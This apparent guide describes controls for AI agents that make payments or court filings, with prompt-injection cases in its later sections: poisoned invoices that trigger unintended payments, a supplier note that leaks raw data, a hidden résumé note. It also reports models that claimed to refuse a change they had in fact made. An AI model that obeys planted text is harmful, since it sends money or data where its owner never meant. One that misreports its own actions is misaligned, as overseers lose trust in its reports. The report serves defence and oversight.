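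The table shows how long two offices would take to collect these trials. The lender studied by Guda and colleagues handled about 100 cases a day before it introduced agents. The law firm, an invented example, makes 40 payments a month from its trust account.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Lender | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3 days | 7 to 8 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days | More than 6 years |
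| 1 in 12,000 | About 36,000 | About a year | About 75 years |

The last row shows the accuracy that the payment agent in the earlier example would need to match the expected loss from unchecked drafting. These totals also assume no errors. With one error, the company needs 473 trials instead of 299 to show an error rate below 1%.

A busy office can collect its trials while the agent only proposes payments. Each time, a clerk works out the correct payment independently, and the office compares the two. If the clerk just glances at the agent's answer and agrees, the comparison is weak evidence that the agent was right. The law firm will probably have replaced its software before it reaches 2,995 payments. It could use test cases from a vendor or other firms, but for trust money it has good reason to let the agent only propose payments and have a lawyer release them.

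There is reason to require 2,995 perfect payments from an agent but not from a new bookkeeper. A bookkeeper usually starts under supervision, works slowly enough for others to notice a problem, and still has limits after years in the job. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, makes a similar comparison in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026), asking why an agent should have looser limits than a seasoned portfolio manager. Agents are also easier to test, because a company can run thousands of test cases overnight, which it could never ask of a job applicant.

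### Test cases that resemble live work

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the work the agent will do. Suppose 5% of a company's invoices come from suppliers that have just changed banks, and the agent gets one in five of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 1%. A random sample of 299 invoices would include about 15 such cases and probably expose the fault. If the testers used only invoices from suppliers whose bank details hadn't changed, the agent could pass all 299.

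To show an error rate below 1% on invoices with changed bank details alone, the company would need to test 299 of them. They make up 5% of all invoices, so a random sample would need nearly 6,000 invoices to include that many. It is quicker to collect the unusual cases deliberately and report their results separately. Running one invoice 299 times is no substitute for testing 299 different ones, although IMDA recommends some repeated runs as well as varied test data.

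The test set should also include old documents. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers questionnaires about a firm's security and legal compliance. Early in development, it gave inaccurate answers when its files included expired policies or past questionnaires based on them. A test with only current documents would have missed this. The developers fixed the problem by labelling each document with details such as its version and expiry date, and by restricting the agent to relevant, current documents.

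An agent's read access needs its own tests. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, checked whether an agent at the property company City Developments revealed information to staff who were not authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts across four business areas. They asked increasingly indirect questions from accounts with restricted access, such as a question about a hotel's revenue from a property employee's account, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. A law firm could use the same method to check that an agent working for one client does not reveal another's files.

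Even a perfect sample of ordinary work provides little evidence of how an agent will handle attacks. The rule assumes that difficult cases turn up at random, but a fraudster who finds an invoice format that fools the agent will send it repeatedly. Security testers have to look for such cases on purpose, however many legitimate invoices the agent has been tested on.

### Results from office work

Companies that describe their agents often report speed. At the lender, most cases now finish the same day instead of in two to three days, though those sent to human reviewers can take up to a week. Cyber Sierra reports that its agent cut the work on a questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a large financial institution in Hong Kong. Neither figure shows how many answers were correct.

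A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies came closer to legal and administrative filing. In one part, an agent used a web browser to help citizens apply for social assistance. Testers checked whether it left out personal details the application did not need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. According to its logged reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. In a court filing, the same behavior could put a client's medical history on the public record. In another part of the trial, the agent struggled to copy long passages accurately because it was reading from screenshots. IMDA's summary gives no percentages, so the trial is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often agents fail.

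Khurdi's before-and-after database checks were a stronger test, but 20 tasks are too few to represent a year of bookkeeping. None of these results gives an error rate for paying invoices or filing court documents, so an organisation that wants an agent to do either unsupervised will have to measure the error rate on its own invoices or filings.

### Changes after admission

Trials test the model together with its instructions, its tools and the documents it reads, so when a vendor replaces the model, the old results are no longer enough to justify admitting the agent. The new model may be more accurate on average and still fail on a type of invoice that the old one handled well. IMDA suggests a full review for major changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, and a lighter one for minor edits to the agent's instructions. Changes in the business can also trigger a review. If a company that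 has only paid domestic suppliers starts buying from abroad, its agent will face cases that the original trials did not include, even though the software is the same.

Requiring a full retest after every update could discourage companies from installing improvements, including security fixes. Saved test cases reduce the work, because the company can run the new model on all 299 in a copy of its payment system without moving any money. But if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same 299 cases, a perfect score shows mainly that it can handle those cases, so each round needs some new ones.

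GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding assistants in stages. It started in October 2025 with its own staff and low-risk systems, and did not let the assistants connect to outside tools. It then began extending them to developers in other agencies. A finance department could also introduce a new model in stages. It could keep using the old version for payments while the new one only proposes them, then let the new one pay small invoices once it has passed the trials.

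## Checking each action outside the AI model

An agent that has passed hundreds of trials can still propose a wrong payment. For example, a company may require its finance manager to approve any payment above $1,000. If this rule is only in the model's instructions, the model will usually follow it. But if it misses the rule once, on an $8,400 repair invoice for instance, the payment software will accept the request and the bank will pay without the manager's approval. Payment software that rejects unapproved requests above $1,000 stops the mistake before it reaches the bank.

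Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, for the shared platforms on which bank staff build their own agents. Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and his coauthors want forbidden types of action to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". A company can test a claim that an action is unavailable, because one forbidden payment that goes through disproves it. An auditor could use the agent's login in a copy of the payment system, request $1,001 without approval and check whether the system blocks it. Testing an instruction is less conclusive, because trials without a failure can only set an upper limit on the failure rate.

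Instructions to the model are still worth writing because they reduce the number of requests the software has to refuse. They also cover judgments that fixed rules can't, such as whether an invoice looks odd enough to mention to a colleague.

The approach comes from computer security, where engineers in the 1970s described a "reference monitor", a single mechanism that every attempt to use a protected resource passes through. Nobody can bypass or tamper with it, and it is simple enough to examine thoroughly. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), by Gong, Samawi and Medda of University College London, applies the idea to agents that handle money. The researchers argue that "a component cannot reliably police authority it can also bypass."

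### From request to payment

In the design by Gong and colleagues, the agent submits its proposed action as a form with typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. An amount has to be a number and a payee has to be an entry in the supplier file, so "pay the repair people what we owe them" is not a valid request. For the repair invoice, the form might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
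| Agent | AP-014 |
| Payee | Supplier 2207, the repair firm |
| Receiving account | Ends in 4471 |
| Amount | $8,400.00 |
| Purpose | Invoice 5513, purchase order 908 |

The policy check first confirms that AP-014 is a registered agent whose access has not expired. It then looks up the agent's mandate, which is what someone with the right to authorise it has allowed it to do. Where several people are involved, the mandate covers only what all of them permit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a bank's customer-service staff. If the customer has authorised transfers of up to $5,000, the employee may handle up to $2,000 and the task is a $900 refund, the agent can move $900. It cannot access another customer's account, because that customer has authorised nothing.

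Next, the software compares the receiving account with the supplier file, looks for an earlier payment of the same invoice and checks the amount against the $1,000 limit. Because the request is for $8,400, the software holds it until the finance manager approves. It applies the rules in force at that moment, so if the company suspended the repair firm this morning, an approval from last week is no longer enough.

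When the request passes, the software issues a token, a digitally signed permit for this payment and no other. The token includes a hash, a short code calculated from the fields of the request. Changing a single digit of the account number would produce a different code. The payment software then applies its own test before it contacts the bank:

**Execute(*I*, *t*) only if Verify(*τ*) and Bind(*τ*, *h*(*I*)) and *t* < *t*ₑₓₚ and Unused(*n*)**

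Here *I* is the request and *t* is the current time. The token *τ* must carry a valid signature, and the hash inside it must match *h*(*I*), the hash of the request that arrived. The token must not have passed its expiry time, *t*ₑₓₚ, and its one-time number, *n*, must be unused. The payment software accepts the token and marks the number as used in a single step.

These conditions protect the request between the check and the payment. Without the hash, a request could pass the check with the repair firm's account number but reach the bank with a stranger's. An agent that received no confirmation because of a slow connection might also resend the request and, without the one-time number, pay the repair firm twice.

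A law firm can protect a motion in the same way, with a hash of the final document, the case number and the type of filing. If somebody swaps an exhibit after the lawyer approves the motion, the filing software will not upload the filing. The court's system relies on the registered lawyer's login and does not check the firm's token, so the firm has to keep that login inside the filing software, where the agent cannot reach it. The company's bank credentials need the same protection, because an agent that can use the bank's website with a saved password can bypass the checks.

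### Missing information

If the software cannot confirm a material fact, it rejects the request or passes it to a person. Engineers call this failing closed. For example, when the supplier file is offline, no invoice is paid, even though most of the waiting payments are probably correct.

Refusing an action can also cause harm. A late payment to the repair firm may incur a small fee, but if an opposition brief sits in a queue on the last of its 14 days, the client may lose the motion. Gong and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide on a manual route before an outage, including who may authorise actions, what evidence they must keep and how the office will later reconcile those actions with the normal records. For a court deadline, the lawyer could log in and file the document manually. Without such a plan, staff under pressure will probably improvise, for example by giving the agent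 the password directly.

Every refusal also needs a fixed reason code, such as "amount above limit" or "approval missing". The model may add its own explanation, which can help a developer find a fault, but in Gong and colleagues' design that explanation does not affect the decision. This is sensible because some models in Khurdi's tests reported refusing a change they had in fact made.

### The University College London experiment

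In August 2026, Gong and colleagues reported testing this design on 48 invented cases, 12 each in corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. In each area, two cases were legitimate, nine involved an unauthorised action, and one involved an authorised payment for a service that never arrived.

The researchers ran every case through three versions of the system. In the first, the agent could reach the payment software directly. In the second, which had a prompt-based policy, the software that coordinates the agent made common checks but did not tie the result to the payment. The third used the separate check and its single-use tokens.

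| Unauthorised action (4 cases each) | Direct agent | Prompt-based policy | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount above the limit | Let through | Blocked | Blocked |
| Asset outside the mandate | Let through | Blocked | Blocked |
| Expired mandate | Let through | Blocked | Blocked |
| Missing approval | Let through | Blocked | Blocked |
| Out-of-date policy | Let through | Let through | Blocked |
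| Prompt injection | Let through | Let through | Blocked |
| Recipient changed after the check | Let through | Let through | Blocked |
| Payment route changed after the check | Let through | Let through | Blocked |
| Second use of one authorisation | Let through | Let through | Blocked |
| **Let through, out of 36** | **36** | **20** | **0** |

All three versions passed the eight legitimate cases. The prompt-based policy handled the simplest violations, and only four of its 20 failures involved prompt injection. Even a perfectly obedient model could have failed the other 16, because it would have applied outdated rules or finished its check before somebody changed or repeated the request. The experiment therefore tests whether a check is bound to the payment at least as much as it tests whether models follow instructions.

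In the four cases where the service never arrived, the direct agent and the prompt-based policy marked the job complete as soon as the money had moved. The version with the separate check kept each case open as an unresolved difference, with a named person responsible for writing off the loss. It also filled in all 13 of the researchers' evidence fields, compared with 38.5% for the direct agent and 53.8% for the prompt-based policy. A reviewer could reconstruct every decision made by the separate check but none made by the other two versions.

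The experiment did not use a live model. The researchers wrote the attacks, the two weaker versions and the defence, so the results follow from the mechanisms they built into each version. For example, software will accept a token a second time unless it records that the token has been used. The defence's result of zero shows that the mechanism works as designed against the attacks it was designed for. Gong and colleagues warn that 20 out of 36 is not a general failure rate for prompt-based controls.

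They also left out the attacks that would worry a bank most, including stolen signing keys, faults in the checking software and misuse of the power to change its rules. Eight legitimate cases are too few to show how often the check would wrongly hold up a payment. If it wrongly stopped 2% of 10,000 payments a month, staff would have to release 200 by hand and might start doing so without looking. A stronger test would give an independent team a working version with a live model and let the team try to move money.

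### The SAFR proposal

A month earlier, on 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms had published a white paper with a similar design, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. "Runtime" here means the moment when an agent tries to act, as opposed to the tests before a company starts using it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* summarises its four components:

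- **Agent identity** matches each proposed action to a registered agent before any other check begins.
- **The controls repository** is the institution's rulebook, which draws on its own policies, regulation, product rules and customers' mandates.
- **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and decides what happens to it.
- **The audit log** records every decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

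The agent submits what SAFR calls a governance envelope, a structured record of the intended action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. The engine then returns one of four outcomes. For a company's invoices, it might auto-execute a matched $600 bill, escalate the $8,400 bill to the finance manager and deny a payment to an account not on the supplier file. The fourth outcome is to observe, which lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring. That could suit a first $50 payment to a new supplier, but it would be a poor choice for a large transfer that nobody can reverse.

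SAFR is less strict than the London design in one respect. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes controls that include both fixed rules, such as exposure limits, and tests, often probabilistic, of the quality of the agent's evidence. A probabilistic test can catch a suspicious-looking invoice that a fixed rule would miss, but it can also be wrong, and an attacker may learn to fool it. A cautious company would let these tests stop or escalate a payment but never override a fixed limit.

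According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can install SAFR by building agents that produce the record before each action, or by placing a gateway between its existing agents and the outside systems they call. A gateway suits a company that cannot rewrite the agent it bought, provided every route to the bank passes through the gateway.

In either case, the check should not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but consistent record of the agent's steps. Boksic has a commercial interest in this point, as an employee of Treblle, which sells software that keeps an independent record of this traffic, but the point is still a good one. If the agent reports that invoice 5513 matches purchase order 908, the policy check should fetch both documents and compare them.

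Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with its subsidiary Bank of Singapore supplied examples for the white paper, according to Fintech News Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia lists more efficient routine payments among the results but gives no figures for how many wrong payments were stopped or how many legitimate ones were delayed. The examples suggest that large firms find the design workable, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents losses.

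SAFR is a proposal that no firm has to adopt. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. In its commentary *Singapore*, the consultancy Charltons Quantum still advises firms to expect questions about SAFR in inspections, because MAS's earlier voluntary AI frameworks came to shape its conversations with firms. This is a prediction, and MAS's guidelines of October 2026 remain the firmer statement of what it expects.

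The general idea has support outside Singapore. A 2026 IMF note lists separating decision-making from execution as an emerging safeguard for payments by agents. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a system that governs the same step for agents in financial markets.

### Control of the check itself

A separate program offers little protection if the people who run the agent can also change the program. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) analyses two versions of a bank transfer that an AI agent proposes. Both versions contain the same parts, including a policy service and a boundary that can refuse the transfer, so a diagram of the components would look the same for both. In one version, a single party controls all the parts, their passwords and their software updates, so that party can complete the transfer alone. In the other, a second party controls the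 boundary, its rules and its updates, so neither party can complete the transfer without the other.

The framework asks whether the agent's side can defeat the check in any of four ways. In a company that pays invoices, they might look like this:

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing the rule | The agent's developer can raise the $1,000 limit. |
| Supplying all the facts | The agent can edit the supplier file that the check relies on. |
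| Disabling the check | The agent's administrator can switch the check to a test mode that passes everything. |
| Going around it | The agent still has an old login for the bank's website. |

The easiest weakness to miss is that the agent supplies all the facts the check uses, because the rule itself can be sound and impossible to change. Suppose the software refuses to pay any account that is not on the supplier file. If the agent can add accounts to that file, it can add a stranger's account on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, and the check will confirm only that two entries by the same agent match. AP-014 therefore has no permission to edit supplier files.

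Human approvals can fail in the same way. Wu and colleagues consider a payment that needs approval from two of three managers. If one IT administrator can reset all three managers' passwords, that administrator can supply both approvals. The number of approvers therefore overstates the protection unless a different person controls each account.

The three work for Havenlon, a Chinese security company, and their paper analyses hypothetical systems without observing any in use. Its conclusions also depend on listing every route to the payment, and a forgotten maintenance login would change them. Full independence may be unrealistic for a firm with ten employees and one part-time IT contractor, but the firm can still ask its bank to enforce a daily limit that neither the agent nor the contractor can change.

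### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock markets had to deal with fast automated orders well before AI agents existed. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. It requires controls that reject orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer with a fast trading program cannot be the only one checking that program's orders.

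On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's system sent millions of orders to the exchanges, and the firm's limit was not connected to them. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

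According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had no software to stop orders that would exceed it. The firm relied on staff who watched positions on a screen after the trades had taken place. Its systems had also sent employees 97 emails that referred to the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

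Knight's program had no AI model and nobody had fed it deceptive input, so the case is not evidence of how often agents fail. It is relevant because a hard limit works whatever the cause of an error. Software that blocked new orders once the account reached $2 million would have worked equally well whether the orders came from a faulty server, a model's mistake or a thief.

The case also shows why a limit on each action is not enough. Knight's losses came from a huge number of orders, many of them unremarkable on their own. An agent that may pay invoices of up to $1,000 could send 500 payments of $900 in an afternoon, a total of $450,000, without exceeding its limit. The policy check therefore also has to count payments and add up their value over an hour or a day.

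The market access rule did not protect Knight either, though it had been in force for about a year. The firm had a limit, but only on paper. Hsu and colleagues propose a test that would have exposed this problem. Under the test, a claim about an agent's controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

### Prompt injection against payment agents

An attacker who can get an agent to misuse its own access does not need to steal a password. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, describes a poisoned invoice that a company's payment agent has permission to read. The invoice leads the agent to request a payment its owner never intended, although the agent logs in properly and uses the normal channel. The draft compares this with business email compromise, a long-established fraud in which a criminal poses as a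 supplier and persuades an employee to use a new account number. Stronger passwords do not prevent either fraud, because the payer is genuine and the login is valid.

Models are vulnerable because instructions and documents both reach them as text. Developers train models to treat an invoice as information only, with partial success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants tried 1.8 million prompt injections on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 (about 3.3%) made an agent break its rules, in some cases by taking illicit financial actions. The researchers then tried a selection of the attacks on 19 models, and nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

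A low success rate gives limited protection when an attacker can easily try many times. If each poisoned invoice had a 3.3% chance of working and the attempts were independent, a criminal who sent 50 would succeed at least once about four times in five. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a company may notice the first few. Those models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may resist more of the attacks. But a company that relies only on a model's resistance has to measure it again with every new model.

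A policy check reduces what a successful injection can achieve. Suppose planted text causes the agent to try to send the repair firm's $8,400 to another account. The software refuses the payment because that account is not on the supplier file, whatever effect the text had on the model. The agent also lacks permission to change the supplier file, so if the text causes it to try that first, its request goes to a person.

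Some attacks fit within the rules. A criminal who controls an approved supplier's email account could invoice the company $900 for work the supplier never did. If the agent may pay on an invoice alone, the payment passes the check because every field is valid. The money goes to the supplier's real account, so the criminal still has to get it out. Requiring a matching purchase order makes this fraud harder. Planted text can also influence the summary an agent writes for an approver, so the approver should see the request's fields and the original invoice.

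### Genuine invoices and wise motions

Software can confirm that an invoice carries the right account number, but not that anyone repaired the roof. Gong and colleagues sort the matters behind a transaction by whether software can enforce them, can only record that somebody vouched for them, or must leave them to human judgement. Applied to the invoice and the motion, the division looks like this:

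| | The invoice | The motion |
|---|---|---|
| Software can enforce | The amount is within the limit and the account is on file. | The document is the version the lawyer approved. |
| Software can record who vouched | The site manager confirmed that the repair took place. | The lawyer confirmed that the cited cases exist and support the argument. |
| A person has to judge | Whether $8,400 was a fair price | Whether filing the motion now helps the client |

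A signature in the middle row proves only that the site manager made a statement, which may still be false. More technology does not remove this limit. In a second part of their study, Gong and colleagues examined 1,700 transactions from a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can inspect, and identified 1,193 as payments made with a particular kind of digital authorisation. For each payment they could see the amount and the paying and receiving addresses, but not whether an institution had approved it, an AI agent had started it, or the buyer had received anything in return.

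The rules can also be wrong. At the lender that Guda and colleagues studied, the agents used an outdated policy. A separate check using the same policy would have enforced the mistake on every applicant, with a valid reason code each time. A central check can spread errors more widely than a single agent does, because one wrong limit applies to every agent that uses the check. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for each rule, review it and approve changes to it.

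In *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 discussion paper that sets no requirements, the Dubai Financial Services Authority asks whether firms control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. An agent told to reduce overdue bills could pay every invoice on the day it arrives, keep each payment within the agent's limit, and still leave the company unable to meet its payroll. A rule requiring a minimum account balance would prevent this, but only if someone had foreseen the problem.

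A rule can check even less when the action is filing a motion. Filing software can require a lawyer's approval and confirm that the court receives the approved document, but it cannot verify that the lawyer read the document before approving it.

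## Authority thresholds and human approval

Companies decided who could approve a payment long before they had agents. A schedule of delegated authority usually sets bands of amounts and names the job that can approve each band. Larger sums need a second signature, and the owner or the board keeps some decisions at any amount, such as taking out a loan. The company that pays repair invoices through agent AP-014 might adapt its schedule like this:

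| Action | Rule for staff | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay up to $1,000 | A clerk may pay | The agent may pay a matched invoice |
| Pay over $1,000, up to $25,000 | The finance manager approves | The agent proposes, the finance manager approves |
| Pay over $25,000 | The finance manager and the owner approve | The agent proposes, both approve |
| Take out a loan | The owner decides | The agent may only collect the documents |

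The staff rules also depend on unwritten safeguards. A clerk can enter only so many invoices in a day, and would probably mention a supplier that billed five times in one morning. An agent may have no such daily limit and may not mention the supplier, so its written rules also need limits on totals.

Segregation of duties applies to AI agents too. Palacio would bar AI systems from approving their own actions or validating their own outputs. The rule must also cover the people who instruct an agent, because a clerk who tells it to pay a bill and then approves its request has both initiated and authorized the payment. Gong and colleagues therefore require approvers to be independent as well as eligible.

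Law firms reserve decisions for people based more on the type of decision than on the amount of money involved. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, would let agents sort new enquiries alone and draft demand letters for a lawyer to check, but never handle the final negotiation of a settlement. A person would also have to approve every message to a client, an opponent or a court, so that an agent cannot commit the firm to something nobody authorised.

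### Where to set the limit

A company can work out roughly when a review is worth its cost. Let *A* be the amount of a payment, *p* the chance that it is wrong, and *u* the share of a wrong payment that the company cannot recover. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *u* × *A*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of the errors prevents that share of the loss, so the review saves *p* × *d* × *u* × *A*. If the review costs *c*, including the manager's time and any delay, it is worthwhile when:

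**A > c / (p × d × u)**

Suppose a review costs $15, the agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the company permanently loses 60% of the money when a wrong payment goes out. The threshold is then 15 / (0.001 × 0.8 × 0.6), or $31,250. If payments to new payees go wrong 1% of the time, their threshold is $3,125. With a single limit of $10,000, the manager would review many safe payments to familiar suppliers, while risky $5,000 payments to new payees would go out unreviewed.

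The error rate is usually the least certain of these figures, and the clean trials from before the agent's admission put an upper limit on it. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises as evidence builds up:

| Clean trials | Highest plausible error rate | Review payments above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About $220 |
| 95 | 3.1% | About $1,000 |
| 299 | 1% | About $3,125 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About $31,250 |

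AP-014's limit of $1,000 would therefore suit an agent that had completed about 95 varied trials without an error.

Like the expected-loss formula, this one uses averages and leaves out harms that have no price, so a company that could not survive a $30,000 loss should set its review limit lower than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that errors are accidental. A thief who learns that nobody reviews payments below $3,125 will send invoices for $3,000, so the company also needs to check a random sample of payments below the limit.

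### Actions that need approval at any amount

A changed bank account number on a supplier's file redirects every later payment. If the repair firm bills $8,400 a month and takes three months to complain, $25,200 has gone to the wrong account. The *A* in the formula should be that total, not the zero on the request form. The error rate is probably higher too, because business email compromise relies on this kind of change. Before the change is approved, someone should call the supplier on a number the company already had, since the number in the email may belong to a fraudster.

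A court filing has no amount to compare with a threshold. A badly timed motion could lose the client the case, and nobody can reliably put a figure on that loss beforehand. An approval rule based on the type of action requires no such estimate.

Every increase to a limit also needs approval from someone who neither runs the agent nor benefits from faster payments. But any manager should be able to lower a limit immediately in an emergency.

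Some users care less about the amount involved than about other features of an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports what software practitioners said in interviews and a survey about the permissions they give agents. They cared whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

### Limits on totals

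A limit of $10,000 per payment allows ten payments of $9,500, which total $95,000. The policy check's running total can prevent this, depending on how the software counts.

Suppose the company also sets a limit of $20,000 in any 24 hours. The software would pay two invoices of $9,500 and hold the third. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could send two payments just before and two just after, and move $38,000 within minutes. The software also has to count each payment when it authorises it, before the bank confirms it. Otherwise ten requests that arrive together could each be checked against a total of zero and pass.

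A limit on total payments to each supplier catches a large bill split into small ones, and a limit across all suppliers catches money spread among several accounts. A company with five agents also needs a shared limit, because five separate allowances of $20,000 add up to $100,000. These limits will sometimes stop legitimate work. For example, 40 genuine invoices may fall due on the same day at the end of the month, and a manager might have to approve them as a batch.

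Adding up amounts does not catch harm from a combination of steps that move no money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which the agent then asks to send. A check of that request alone finds nothing wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

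The researchers built a monitor that tracks which documents each file came from, and tested it with two small AI models. Across 120 malicious runs per model, the agents completed 52 and 58 unauthorised actions without the monitor. When the software blocked whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess, the totals fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the monitor had access to only some of the agent's steps, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell much further, to 76.7%. An office that cannot record everything its agent does would have to accept many false stops or leave some cases to a person.

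### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of errors independently, 1% get past both (10% × 10%). If each still misses 10% overall, but the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 6% get past both (10% × 60%), which is six times as many.

Two reviewers tend to miss the same errors when they look at the same screen, have had the same training, or assume the other checked carefully. A second agent built on the same model may also repeat the first agent's misjudgements, so its approval is a poor substitute for a person's.

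The threshold formula helps explain why companies keep second signatures for large sums. If the first reviewer catches 90% of errors, an independent second reviewer catches another 9% of all errors. At $15 per review and a 0.1% error rate, the second review is worth its cost for sums above about $278,000. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, the second review catches only another 4% and the threshold rises to $625,000. A second signature also makes it harder for one dishonest manager to steal, which can justify it at much lower amounts.

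### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly paid out almost $900 million in a transaction that three people had approved and that involved no AI agent. The Second Circuit describes the error in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, the bank was supposed to send the lenders only interest. The easiest way to do this in its loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the loan as if Revlon were repaying it in full, then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that the money stayed in the bank.

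Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to handle such a payment. An employee of Wipro, a contractor in India, entered it, a Wipro team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The software, Flexcube, sent money out by default. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to change three fields on the screen, but all three believed changing one was enough. They saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not include the amount. Because they expected the interest to leave, the warning did not alert them to the mistake.

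Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but 10 kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to, because Revlon was in deep financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. In February 2021, the trial court ruled that they could keep the money. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years.

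All 10 then agreed to return their share of $504 million, and the judge dismissed the case that December, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory*. Lawyers for both sides had told the court that about three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The bank could recover the money, but it took more than two years of litigation.

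A fourth reviewer with the same belief about the wash account would probably have approved the payment too. A comparison with a separate record would have been more useful. Revlon had sent Citibank the money for the interest that afternoon, so software could have compared the incoming and outgoing amounts and stopped the payment because they differed by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Experiments with people who supervise agents

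People make similar mistakes when they supervise agents. They accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention after many requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before a failure reveals the problem.

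Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That could be reasonable if almost all the requests are safe, so the company's test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made automated review the default for many customers, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

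People approve unrequested actions for reasons other than fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time, although the session was short and the screen described each action in plain language. About a third let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Some may have liked the idea, particularly as the money was imaginary. A finance manager, who spends someone else's money, has less freedom to approve a purchase because it seems useful.

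People may also be confident when they are wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. The code passed a set of automatic checks, but the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they succeeded and 5.8 when they failed. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not. An approver could similarly assume that an invoice is correct because the policy check found it within the limit.

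Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ran nine realistic office and everyday scenarios with 303 people. In one, a hidden note in a résumé caused the agent to favour a job applicant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack correctly. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

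None of these experiments used trained accountants approving real payments, who may be more careful. But the results cast doubt on the 80% catch rate in the threshold example. If the finance manager caught only 13.6% of errors, the formula would put the threshold at about $184,000 instead of $31,250. The company should then improve the review rather than let the agent pay $184,000 alone, because the manager would catch too few errors to make a $15 review worthwhile on smaller payments.

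### Fewer and better-chosen requests

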